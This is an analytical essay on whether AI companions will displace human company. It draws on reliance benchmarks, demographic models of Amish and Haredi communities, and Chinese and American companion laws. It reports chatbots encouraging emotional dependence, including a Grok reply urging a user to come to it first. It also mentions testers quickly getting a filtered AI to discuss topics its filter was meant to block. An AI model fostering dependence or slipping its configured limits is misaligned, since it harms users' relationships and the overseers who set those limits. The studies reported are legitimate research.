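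Until recently, a child could learn to talk, cook or pray only by spending time with people who already knew how, so every culture that lasted had to keep its young among other people. An AI that teaches a girl to read, and comforts her when she gets a word wrong, makes that less necessary.

One reader objected that the same argument would apply to the Xhosa. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to carry them, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another pointed out that even if an idea doesn't need people, it won't necessarily tend to harm them.

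The survival of the Xhosa also suggests that people stopped believing the prophecy because everyone saw it fail, not because its believers died. People can learn from such failures whether or not AIs repeat the idea. But the prophecy named a day, whereas any harm from AI company would probably come slowly and have several possible causes. For now, people also choose which AIs to use, so a companion has to appeal to them, but it can do that without being good for them.

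Kulveit adds that losing influence over culture will "probably feel fine", because the new culture will include reasons to see the change as progress. A generation that preferred AI company would have its reasons, and might think its grandparents put up with bad company because they had nothing better.

### How fast AI could change what children want

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows what the speed of such a change depends on. A share *q* of the young strongly prefer humans. Parents pass on their own type, whichever it is, with probability *d*. If they fail, the child learns from AI with weight *m* or from peers with weight 1 − *m*. Peers teach the preference with probability *q*, because that is how common it is among them, and AI teaches it with probability *s*. The share in the next generation is

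q′ = dq + (1 − d)[ms + (1 − m)q]

which rearranges to

q′ − s = [1 − (1 − d)m](q − s)

In each generation, the gap between the share of the young who prefer humans and how often AI teaches that preference shrinks by the fraction (1 − d)m. Here d is how often parents succeed in passing on their own preference, and m is AI's share of the outside influence. If parents succeed half the time, the gap shrinks by 10% when AI supplies a fifth of the outside influence and by 40% when it supplies four fifths. The table assumes that 90% of the young prefer humans at the start and that AI teaches this preference 30% of the time.

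| Generation | d = 0.5, m = 0.2 | d = 0.5, m = 0.8 | d = 0.9, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 85% |
| 2 | 79% | 52% | 81% |
| 3 | 74% | 43% | 77% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 70% |
| 10 | 51% | 30% | 56% |

Very effective parents with a lot of AI around them do about as well as average parents with a little. Parents slow the change but don't stop it, and every column eventually settles at 30%.

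If AI mirrors its users, *s* equals *q* and preferences don't change, however much time children spend with it. An AI that learned from the writing of the 2020s and was never updated would slow change by pulling later generations back towards what people wanted then. The direction of change therefore depends on what AI teaches children, and the time they spend with it affects only the speed.

The model is too gloomy about parents in one respect. It assumes that those who don't care about human company work as hard to pass on their indifference as others do to pass on their preference. Suppose instead that devoted parents succeed 80% of the time and indifferent ones only 20%. Even if AI never teaches the preference at all (*s* = 0), it can now survive:

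| AI's share of outside influence (m) | Share preferring humans in the long run |
|---|---|
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 75% or more | 0% |

In the model, devoted parents can counter the influence of a hostile AI until it supplies three quarters of what children learn outside the family. Near that point, a small increase in the AI's influence does a great deal of damage. The model assumes that every family has the same number of children, though real families vary.

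### What current models teach

Nobody has measured *s*, but researchers and companies have looked at how models respond to people who are growing attached to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people, and recommends replying that the AI is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". On the company's own automated test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version.

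*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, similarly says that Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Both companies are therefore aiming for a fairly high *s*.

An independent test found more mixed results. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 messages to four models, including some from imaginary users who preferred AI to people, and had another AI grade the replies. All four models encouraged companionship more often than they set limits. But they rarely presented AI as better than people, which was the least common of the encouraging traits. Claude was the most likely to steer users towards other people when users talked about love or friendship, but among the least likely to set limits when users seemed vulnerable.

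Follow-up questions that prolong a conversation also counted in the test as a way to keep users. OpenAI's recommended reply ends with one, asking what makes talking to the AI feel easier or better than talking to people. Answering might help someone see what is missing from their friendships, but it also keeps them talking to the AI.

A single message can't show how a chatbot responds as a user grows more attached. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had an AI play four adults, including a widower and a student, whose attachment grew over up to 12 exchanges. They ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026, and scored each reply from 0 for setting a limit to 3 for actively encouraging attachment. Average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of xAI's Grok. OpenAI's models scored about 0.4 and Google's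 about 0.8. A newer Grok replied to one user, "Yes, come to me first", and gave as reasons that it was always available and needed no appointments.

The main judge was a Claude model, which also played the users, and Claude models scored best. A judge from OpenAI ranked the eight models in almost the same order, so the ranking is probably sound. But the worst model's score was only 2.4 times the best model's with the OpenAI judge, compared with 7.1 times with the Claude judge. The two judges also agreed poorly on whether a reply endorsed AI as a substitute for people, which is the most important score here.

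Models from the same developer behaved much more alike than models of similar size from different developers, which suggests that training choices matter more than size. Two children in the same class could learn quite different things about human company, depending on which app each uses.

None of this shows what AI teaches children. Singh and colleagues considered including a child among their simulated users but decided against it, because a model ought to treat a child differently. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. Children learn from what works as well as from advice. If a chatbot tells a boy to ring his friends but is then kinder and more interesting than they are, he may learn to prefer its company despite the advice.

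### Whether groups that resist would win out

The model treats the young as one population, but communities also copy and compete with each other. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for creative skill. Each person copies the most skilled member of their group and usually falls short, but results vary, so occasionally someone surpasses the person they copied. AI reduces both the typical shortfall and the variation. These effects are small for people who use it for suggestions and much larger for people who let it do most of the work.

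The next table applies that rule to 1,000 learners. The starting values (a typical shortfall of 2 and a spread of 1) are invented, but the size of AI's effects comes from one of the simulations. Each figure compares the learners with the best person in the previous generation.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | +5.5 |
| For suggestions | −1.1 | +5.5 |
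| To do most of the work | −0.7 | +2.7 |

Someone who lets AI do most of the work performs better than the average neighbour, so the neighbours copy the habit. But the group's best performer then improves only half as fast, so the next generation learns from a less skilled master than it otherwise would have.

In the simulations, heavy AI use took over when everyone could learn from everyone. Light use won in the long run only when people did at least about 90% of their learning within their own group, which left time for its slower advantage to take effect. Groups that avoided AI altogether did not win in either case.

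The argument applies to company only by analogy. Zhong and colleagues admit that data don't strongly support their model even for creative work, and the long-run advantage in the model comes from variety in skill, which has no obvious counterpart in friendship. A community whose members kept one another company might instead gain because they trusted each other and helped in emergencies. If so, the analogy favours people who use AI to practise a difficult conversation and then have it with a person more than it favours people who refuse to use AI.

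Boundaries can also protect people from being exploited. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) imagine a population in which some people are selfish and others cooperate if they expect the same in return. The cooperators adopt AI agents that can only cooperate, which makes their promises believable but lets anyone whose agent can still cheat take advantage of them. Selfish people therefore do better, cooperators become rarer, and eventually nobody wants the cooperative AI. If people can refuse to deal with those whose agents can cheat, the selfish may adopt the cooperative AI too, and cooperators stop becoming rarer, though in other outcomes refusal doesn't help.

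A community that values human company could do something similar if its members made friends only with people who leave their AI companions at home. But it would also have to keep out AI, which may be harder than keeping out people. A strict school can choose its pupils, but if it uses the same few models as every other school, its pupils will learn from the same models as the children it wanted to keep them away from.

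## Whether high-fertility communities will outnumber the rest

A few religious communities control which people their children meet and which machines they use, and these communities also have very large families. The best known are the Amish, Christians in North America who travel by horse and buggy, and the Haredim, strictly observant Orthodox Jews who live mainly in Israel and the United States. Most other people in rich countries have too few children to replace themselves. If this difference in family size lasts long enough, most people could belong to communities that tried to keep AI companions out.

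### Hanson's forecast

In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that world population will soon start to fall, along with output and invention. He thinks attempts to raise birth rates will keep failing because people would have to give up parts of modern culture that they treasure. He expects that births will most likely recover when groups like the Amish outbreed everyone else, as he says Christians once outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. The comparison is loose, since the early Christians also made many converts and the Amish make very few.

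In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a high-fertility community must also be insular to outnumber the rest, because otherwise its children will join the majority and have small families. Whole nations once had distinct cultures and still converged, so he thinks very few groups are isolated enough.

These groups distrust technology that brings members into contact with outsiders, so they would probably distrust chatbots, which are trained on internet text written mostly by outsiders. Their members also see each other often, because they worship together and help one another.

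Hanson makes a large exception for a world that ends ageing or develops fully general AI before the decline sets in. He expects groups that reject technology to lose little once invention has slowed. But if AI keeps inventing things no matter how few people there are, these groups will give up more every year.

### How the Amish decide on a technology

According to The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, the Amish decide whether to accept each new technology, from roller skates to power tools, by weighing it against the Ordnung, the rules that members of a church agree to live by. Congregations usually have 20 to 40 households and can interpret the rules differently.

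A change often begins when someone tries a new tool, perhaps because customers expect it. Others see how it affects his family and his dealings with neighbours. The ministers discuss whether to forbid it, allow it or find a compromise. Twice a year, before communion, the members confirm that they agree on the rules.

The telephone led to a typical compromise. Early in the twentieth century, Amish churches in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, forbade phones in the home, partly because people who could ring a neighbour might stop visiting. Many later allowed several families to share a phone in an unheated shed, where a farmer can call the vet but few people will stay for a long conversation.

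The Amish have more reasons to be cautious about technology than keeping each other company. The scholar Donald Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that they see life as a journey to heaven and fear becoming too attached to this world. Emms writes in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that Amish leaders also worried new technology would weaken people's sense of purpose.

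Rules that churches wrote for other devices can fail to keep out AI. Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's phone number on his flip phone to research an excavating machine, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. Another Amish man got ChatGPT's help with a love letter. Business makes such exceptions more likely, and by 2013 the Amish were already adopting technology faster as more of them ran companies instead of farms.

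Some Amish teenagers now have phones, and their churches now set rules about when to use them. Marylin, an 18-year-old quoted by Amish America, said youth leaders ask her friends to leave their phones alone out of respect for their time together, so they "only check our messages and the time and stuff".

### How fast the two groups are growing

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate, it would reach 431 million in about 200 years, more than the current population of the United States.

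Growth in the latest year was 2.5%, down from about 3.2% a year over the previous eight. The slowdown may be an artifact of counting, because the number of congregations rose by 5.5% in the same year, and the college compiles its estimates from almanacs, newsletters and local informants.

Israel's Haredim are more numerous, but researchers disagree about how many there are. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, identify them by matching government records on things like schooling and place of residence, and get lower figures than Cahaner and Malach (2025) do in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*.

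| | Amish | Haredim in Israel (Regev and Miletzky) | Haredim in Israel (Cahaner and Malach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 421,200 | 1.31 million | 1.45 million |
| Average number of children | 5 or more | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Growth per year | about 3% | 3.45% | 4.2% |
| Share of children who stay | 85% or more | 86.5% | – |

Differences like these add up over decades. Regev and Miletzky expect Haredim to make up about 23% of Israel's population in 2065 if Haredi women go on having an average of 6.2 children, and 18% if they have 5. The official forecast for that year is 32%. Tercatin reports in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* that the Israel Democracy Institute, which published Cahaner and Malach's report, expects the share to reach almost one in four by 2050.

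Both teams find that Haredi families have shrunk. Regev and Miletzky estimate that births per woman fell from 7.3 in 2003 to 6.2 in 2020 and were unchanged in 2023. The rate fell most among Sephardic Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, dropping from 6.9 to 5.3, while Hasidic women still average 7. Haredim are also marrying later. Among those aged 18 to 24, 46% were married in 2014 and about 35% in 2024.

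Haredi fertility has declined more slowly than demographers expected, though. An older forecast, reported in JNS's *The future of Israel’s haredi population*, was that Haredi women would average 5.5 children by 2025–2029. Israel cut child allowances in the early 2000s, and the share of Haredi women with jobs rose from 47% to 81%, according to Ynetnews' *Israel’s high birth rate masks deep socioeconomic challenges, experts warn*. Yet births fell by only about one child per woman.

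Haredi women averaged 4.8 births in 1955. The average rose by half in under 50 years before it began to fall, so it could change as much again, in either direction.

Regev and Miletzky estimate that only 13.5% of young Haredim leave the community, while 1.5% of young non-Haredi Jews join it. This net loss reduces the community's growth from 3.85% a year to 3.45%.

### What happens when some children leave

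A simple model, which is an illustration and not a forecast, shows how much retention matters. Suppose a community triples in each generation before anyone leaves, which takes about six children per woman. Everyone else has about 1.5 children per woman, so their numbers shrink to three quarters in a generation. A share ρ of the community's children stay, and those who leave live like the majority and have small families. If the community makes up a share *c* of the population now, its share in the next generation is

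c′ = 3ρc / [3c + 0.75(1 − c)]

Out of 1,000 people, let 10 belong to the community, and let 85% of children stay. The 10 have 30 children, of whom about 25 stay, and the other 990 people have about 743. The community's share therefore rises from 1% to 3.3%. The table continues the calculation for three levels of retention:

| Generation | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
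| 1 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 6 | 76% | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | 80% | 46% | 17% |
| Long run | 80% | 47% | 20% |

If 85% of children stay, which is close to the real figure for both communities, the community reaches half the population in about four generations. Its share then levels off at 80%, because a large community also has many children who leave. At that point, for every 100 people, the 80 in the community have 240 children, of whom 36 leave. The 20 outsiders have only 15 children, so most outsiders in the next generation grew up in the community.

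If the community keeps a fraction ρ of its children, and ρ is above 0.25, its long-run share of the population is (ρ − 0.25)/0.75. It must therefore keep more than 62.5% of its children to become a lasting majority.

Family size mainly affects how long this takes. If women in the community had four children instead of six, it would need just over six generations to reach half, but it would still level off at 76%. With 85% retention, the community would fall short of a majority only if women had about two children. If half the children left, it could not become a majority however many children women had, because leavers would join the rest at least as fast as the community grew.

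Higher birth rates in the rest of the population may not stop a high-fertility community from becoming the majority. A reader of Hanson's blog suggested robot nannies and AI tutors as ways to make motherhood easier. If they raised everyone else's birth rate to two children per woman, a community that kept 85% of its children would still level off at about 78% of the population. In Israel, where non-Haredi Jewish women average 2.3 births, Haredim would need to keep about 69% of their children in the community to become a lasting majority of Israeli Jews, and they now keep well over that.

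### Whether large families can end the decline

High-fertility communities could outnumber the rest even if world population fell, and researchers disagree about whether inherited family size could reverse such a fall. The United Nations' population forecasts assumed that birth rates in rich countries would settle near a long-run average. In 2019 the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page changed that one assumption to account for the fact that children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and tend to have somewhat larger families themselves. In their forecast, birth rates rose over time and world population was larger than the UN expected.

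The demographer Martin Kolk and colleagues found a similar tendency in a 2014 model, but only if new ways of living that go with smaller families stop appearing. People with large families then gradually outnumber the rest. If new ways of living keep appearing, some children of large families adopt each one, and births can stay low. Having AI companions instead of a partner could be the next such way of living.

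In 2022 Arenberg and colleagues replied to the optimists that passing on a taste for large families isn't enough to keep a group growing. Even high-fertility groups have fewer children than they used to, as the Haredi figures show. Enough of the children must also keep their parents' ways.

In the illustration, the community grows only if more than a third of its children stay. If 40% stay, each generation of the community is 1.2 times as large as the last, but the community never exceeds a fifth of the population. The children who leave join everyone else, and in the long run the whole population grows by 20% a generation. A high-fertility community could therefore end population decline without becoming a majority. Most people would then have ancestors in the community but live outside it, with AI companions if most people there have them.

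### Growing too large to stay apart

The model assumes constant retention, but retention would probably change as a community grew. One of Hanson's readers objected that 300 million Amish could not all live in small rural settlements and would have to move to cities, where they would meet non-Amish people and start having smaller families.

Haredim live in cities and still have large families, so city life need not lower fertility. But it matters who the neighbours are. Haredi women average 7.1 births in the Haredi town of Modi'in Illit and 3.4 in Tel Aviv. Part of the gap must be because Haredim who are more at ease with outsiders choose to live in Tel Aviv.

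The larger problem for the Haredim is money. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and Haredi households pay about a third as much as others in income tax and social and health insurance, according to Cahaner and Malach, who think rising state support helped increase the number of men in full-time religious study. A country can pay for this when Haredim are a seventh of the population, but could hardly do so if they were half. More of the men would have to train for ordinary jobs, and some would train alongside outsiders. The Amish, who usually leave school at about 14, also depend on outsiders to drive them and to staff the hospitals they use.

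A high-fertility community could also keep more of its members as it grows. Today, a young man who wants to leave the Amish has a whole country of other people to join. In a mostly Amish Ohio, he would have fewer places to go and perhaps fewer things to be curious about.

### What AI could do to retention

*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) tells the story of Malki, 21, who grew up in a very insular Hasidic community in Israel and had left about a year earlier. She had learned to see the outside world as monstrous and didn't dare contact the organisations that help people leave, so she turned to an AI. She asked first about daily life, then about how growing up in a large family affects people, what kinds of love there are, and how to tell her parents she was going. AI didn't give her the idea of leaving, since she already had doubts and had used the internet before, but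 she can't imagine having gone through the process without it.

Her account suggests why AI companions might draw more young people out of these communities than websites have. People who leave can lose most of the people they know at once, but they can keep an AI companion. The timing is also bad for the Amish, who choose whether to join the church as young adults, when their parents can no longer easily supervise them.

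Haredi leaders have noticed the danger. The small Skver sect banned its members from using AI at all, according to The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech*. In January 2026, Haredi leaders met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a day of fasting over AI. Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* reports that their main worry was social. One rabbi there feared, much as Turkle does, that people used to agreeable chatbots would be unable to handle friction with one another. But the meeting could not bind anyone, and Byron's *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026) reports that other Haredi groups mocked the attempt at a ban.

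Enforcing a ban would be hard in any case. Some AI services work by text message, so they reach even "kosher" phones that have no browser. Spiriton's team tried a computer in Bnei Brak with the strictest level of filtering, which works partly by giving the AI instructions. Within minutes they got the AI to discuss theologies that deny God exists and to encourage a supposed religious student to join the army. In an informal 2025 survey of ultra-Orthodox Americans, 94% said they used AI at least once a week, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026). The respondents may well be keener on technology than their neighbours.

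The internet offers a precedent for how AI companions might affect these communities. In 2012 about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. The leaders had wanted a total ban but settled for filters. Between 2014 and 2024 the share of Israeli Haredim who used the internet rose from 39% to 68%, yet the community kept growing at close to 4% a year. The internet has not caused a mass departure, although a few more people leaving in every hundred would barely show in those totals.

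An AI companion can also lower a community's birth rate without anyone leaving. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi, told Spiriton about a man who hadn't spoken to his wife for four months. She was having heart-to-heart talks with an AI instead, and the man concluded that she didn't need him. The couple would still count as having stayed in the community, but they might well have fewer children.

AI could also help parents keep their children in the community. Moshe Koppel's organisation built Rav Dicta, a chatbot that uses rabbinic literature to answer questions, after a suggestion from members of the Hasidic movement Chabad. Koppel intends it for study, not to replace a rabbi. A child with a tutor like that could look things up without going onto the rest of the internet. Filters may improve too, since an AI can follow what a conversation is about, whereas older filters mostly blocked websites.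 For now, the founder of one filtering organisation admits that the organisation can't control AI effectively.

AI tutors could also work against the parents. Haredi leaders restrict the teaching of subjects such as maths and languages, partly to keep people in the community. An AI could teach a boy these subjects without his meeting an outside teacher or classmate, but he would then find it easier to earn a living elsewhere. Privacy could also have either effect, since a doubter who can ask an AI forbidden questions in secret may become brave enough to leave or find staying more bearable.

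If AI raised the share of children who leave from 15% to 30%, the community in the illustration would level off at 60% instead of 80%. AI would have to raise the share who leave to 37.5% to prevent a lasting majority. A rise that large seems unlikely in the next few years, given how well Haredi communities have withstood the internet. It seems more likely over four generations, because companions will improve and each generation of parents will have used them more than the last.

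### More than a liking for company

Even if such communities come to outnumber the rest, they would pass on much more than a liking for human company. Regev and Miletzky describe Haredi life as resting on obedience to rabbis, separation from outsiders and religious study for men. Hanson expects the groups that win out to reject many modern technologies and values, and to resist attempts to introduce democracy or tolerance into what they inherit.

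Amish and Haredi communities also discourage close ties with outsiders, and Amish churches shun baptised members who leave. A Haredi leader told Keene that every Jew has a divine spark, that these sparks connect when two Jews study or talk together, and that replacing one of them with a machine would be "sterile". This is a reason to prefer a fellow Jew to a machine, but not a reason to prefer an outsider to one.

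Hanson would like mainstream culture to produce high-fertility offshoots that are insular only about sex, marriage and children, and that keep most other mainstream values. One of them could in principle form around a refusal to let machines replace friends and parents. But religion holds the Amish and the Haredim together, and a shared objection to AI companions might not be enough to keep young members from leaving.

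## Whether laws can protect human company

A government can bind everyone, including the companies that make AI companions, whereas an Amish church can discipline only its own members, who can leave if they object. By late 2026 China and several American states had passed laws on AI companions. The American laws mostly protect children, people at risk of suicide, and users who might mistake a chatbot for a person. China's rules protect these groups too, and they also aim to protect the relationships that adults and children have with other people.

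### China's ban on replacing people

On April 10, 2026, China's internet regulator and four other government bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate a person's character and manner to offer continuing emotional care, company or support. The rules took effect on July 15. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

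Article 10 of China's final rules on human-like AI bars companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' minds or make them dependent, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026). The ban was also in the draft that the regulator published for comment in December 2025, which Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes.

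However, a company's goal is hard to prove. A company could sell a companion to lonely people, watch them stop seeing their friends, and claim that it only meant to comfort them. Article 8 deals with effects, but translators disagree about what it forbids. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins two effects with "and", so a company might break the rule only if its flattery both made users dependent and damaged their relationships. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* treats the two effects as alternatives. Neither reading covers a man who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken instead of calling his mother, because his choice didn't result from flattery.

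Companies must also tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must let users leave at once, which rules out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas described. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion. If a user seems suicidal, the company must step in and alert a guardian or emergency contact.

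The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone has been harmed. Industry estimates put China's companion market at 50 billion yuan in 2025, so a large company has more reason to fear an order to close the service than a fine.

Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports the official concern that young users in particular may retreat from real relationships. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. That figure is alarming if accurate, but the state news agency published it on the day the rules took effect and did not include the wording of the question. A child who gives that answer after a bad week at school also may not feel that way for long.

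The Chinese government supports some kinds of AI companionship. Article 6 encourages firms to develop companions for old people and AI care for children, and the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) note that China's cabinet called for faster development of companion apps in a 2025 policy. Officials apparently want AI to keep people company without replacing other people, but they have no good way to check whether it does. Large providers must file safety assessments, but according to Just Security, these don't treat emotional dependence as a separate category. The assessments also don't cover how often users see their friends.

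The big platforms reacted quickly. Tencent removed user-made characters from its assistant Yuanbao on June 30, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen followed around July 15, after about ten days' notice. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. But people who lost a particular companion could easily find another. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, smaller apps carried on as before, and Doubao's general assistant stayed open to anyone who wanted to talk about a bad day.

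### What American laws protect

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It covers any AI that is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs" and can sustain a relationship, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). That wording seems broad enough to include ChatGPT, which most companion users talk to.

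California's SB 243 requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls SB 243 the first companion law with protections tailored to minors. New York's slightly older law, in force since November 2025, covers suicide and disclosure for users of all ages.

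California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported the law, which lawmakers named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

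The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes the bill as it stood in late June, though legislators may have changed some details before it passed. That version gave companies until July 2027 to comply. Unless a parent changed the settings, a child could talk to a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the company had to delete each conversation within 48 hours. Chatbots could not flatter children excessively, urge them to come back often or claim to be conscious.

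Deleting conversations might protect children's friendships better than the time limit would. A companion that can't remember last week's quarrel with a classmate is a poor substitute for a friend who was there. Under the time limit, a child could still spend two hours a day with a chatbot, nearly three times the 43 minutes that American teenagers spend with friends.

| Law | Status | Minors | Users in crisis | Honest disclosure | Human relationships |
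|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules | In force since July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at all ages |
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | No special rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Yes | Yes, for children | Yes, for children | Indirectly, for children |

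Oregon and Washington have passed AI companion laws that take effect in January 2027. The laws deal mainly with suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, but they also forbid companions from using certain tricks on minors, such as acting abandoned when a child tries to leave.

Xin Yanyan (2026), of Fudan University, compared China's draft with the early American laws. In Xin's account, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide how close to get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators, Xin says, see users as vulnerable and try to protect their ties to other people. California's newer law fits this contrast less well, because its daily limit applies to children whether or not they are in danger.

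The GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check users' ages. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies how they kept companion users safe, but nearly a year later it had not made a rule or taken anyone to court.

### Keeping marriage and therapy human

Other laws reserve a status or a job for people. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred AI from legal personhood. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would also bar AI from marrying, running a company or owning property, so a person could not leave a house to a chatbot companion.

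People already cannot marry a chatbot in Ohio, because marriage requires two people who can consent. The bill would only make it harder for a later court or legislature to change that. It would not stop anyone from living with an AI in every practical sense, and people who want a companion for the evenings may not care whether the state recognises the relationship.

An Illinois law has had a more immediate effect. Since August 2025, it has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy and barred AI from conducting it on its own. This protects one of the jobs in Imas's relational sector, even if patients come to prefer AI, but it can't stop someone from telling ChatGPT about her divorce. Because states can inspect clinics and revoke therapists' licences but have no similar control over friendships, laws of this kind can keep paid roles human much more easily than they can keep people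 spending time together.

### Whether rules change how people spend their time

There is no evidence yet that any law on AI companions has changed how much time people spend together. The Chinese rules have been in force for less than five months, and California's time limits are newer still. The reminders also come too late to affect most users. Even lonely users' conversations with the older chatbot Cleverbot averaged 34 minutes, far short of the two hours that trigger a warning in China.

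Limits on video games are a discouraging precedent. China restricted how long minors could play online in 2019. David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no good evidence that heavy gaming had fallen, although they could not separate children from adults. South Korea banned children under 16 from playing online games after midnight in 2011. One evaluation found that the ban added about a minute and a half to their sleep, and the government dropped it ten years later. Children in both countries could get around the limits by using an adult's identity, as they still can on Chinese companion apps.

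Sunday closing laws did better. For much of American history, many states made shops close on Sundays. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman found that when states repealed these laws, people went to church less often and gave less money to churches. Some of them probably went shopping with friends instead, so it is unclear how much company they lost overall. Still, the study shows that a law can protect a social habit that people partly abandon once they are free to do something else.

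Those laws gave everyone the same hours free, which a family can't do alone. A mother who takes away her son's AI companion may leave him with nobody to meet, because his friends are at home with their own companions. If every child's companion were unavailable from four to six, they could all go to the park. California's June text went only a small way toward this, with a ban on notifications to children during certain hours.

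Even free time doesn't help someone who has nobody to spend it with, and a widow who loses her AI companion under China's new rules doesn't gain human company. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, the journalist Phoebe Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should also find ways to support people who are looking for comfort.

### Whether the barriers could last

On Patel's podcast, Imas pointed out that licensing and other regulation will keep people in some jobs even where customers don't care who does the work. Trammell called such barriers "transitional", including those that reserve lawmaking, judging and jury service for humans. People have changed how they organise politics many times, from small bands of hunter-gatherers to empires. Once AI can run a political system much more efficiently, Trammell expects countries that let it to outcompete the rest.

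A transition can take a long time, though. English juries have decided criminal cases for about 800 years, even though professional judges could do it faster. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for generations after drivers elsewhere learned to fill their own tanks. Oregon had a similar law from 1951 until 2023. If rules on AI companions lasted as long as Oregon's, two generations would grow up under them. But a role can shrink even if it survives. Juries now decide only about 1% of criminal cases in England and Wales.

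The best reply to Trammell is that competition between countries discourages only the barriers that weaken a country. This makes his argument much stronger for human judges than for human friends. Slow courts or an army run by committee might put a country at a real disadvantage, but keeping AI girlfriends away from teenagers would not, because China's whole AI companion market is worth less than a thousandth of its economy. If the limits also led to more marriages and births, as Hess might hope, the country could gain from them.

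Voters may be a bigger threat to such laws than foreign rivals are. Judging by Elon's survey, about 6% of online American adults would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters. This small minority could defeat a restriction that most people support only mildly, and it would grow if companions improved. Unlike the Chinese users who lost a companion in July, Americans in that position would have a vote on the matter.

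American alcohol laws suggest which rules would survive such opposition. Prohibition, which applied to everyone, lasted from 1920 to 1933. The national drinking age of 21 has lasted since 1984, partly because the people it restricts are mostly too young to have much political influence and soon outgrow it. Limits on children's AI companions could last for the same reasons. Limits on adults seem less likely to last, and a ban on marrying an AI might survive only as long as the public opposed such marriages. About 30 American states put bans on same-sex marriage in their constitutions, and the Supreme Court overturned them all in 2015, after public opinion had shifted. Two people who can consent to marry differ greatly from a person and a chatbot, but the overturned bans show that even a constitution may not protect a definition of marriage for long.

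Such laws are also hard to enforce. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks China's rules probably don't apply to companies abroad, so a user who can reach a foreign service may escape them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate. China makes app stores check that companion apps have filed their safety assessments, but when someone runs a model on their own laptop, there is no company to add a reminder or end the conversation after an hour.

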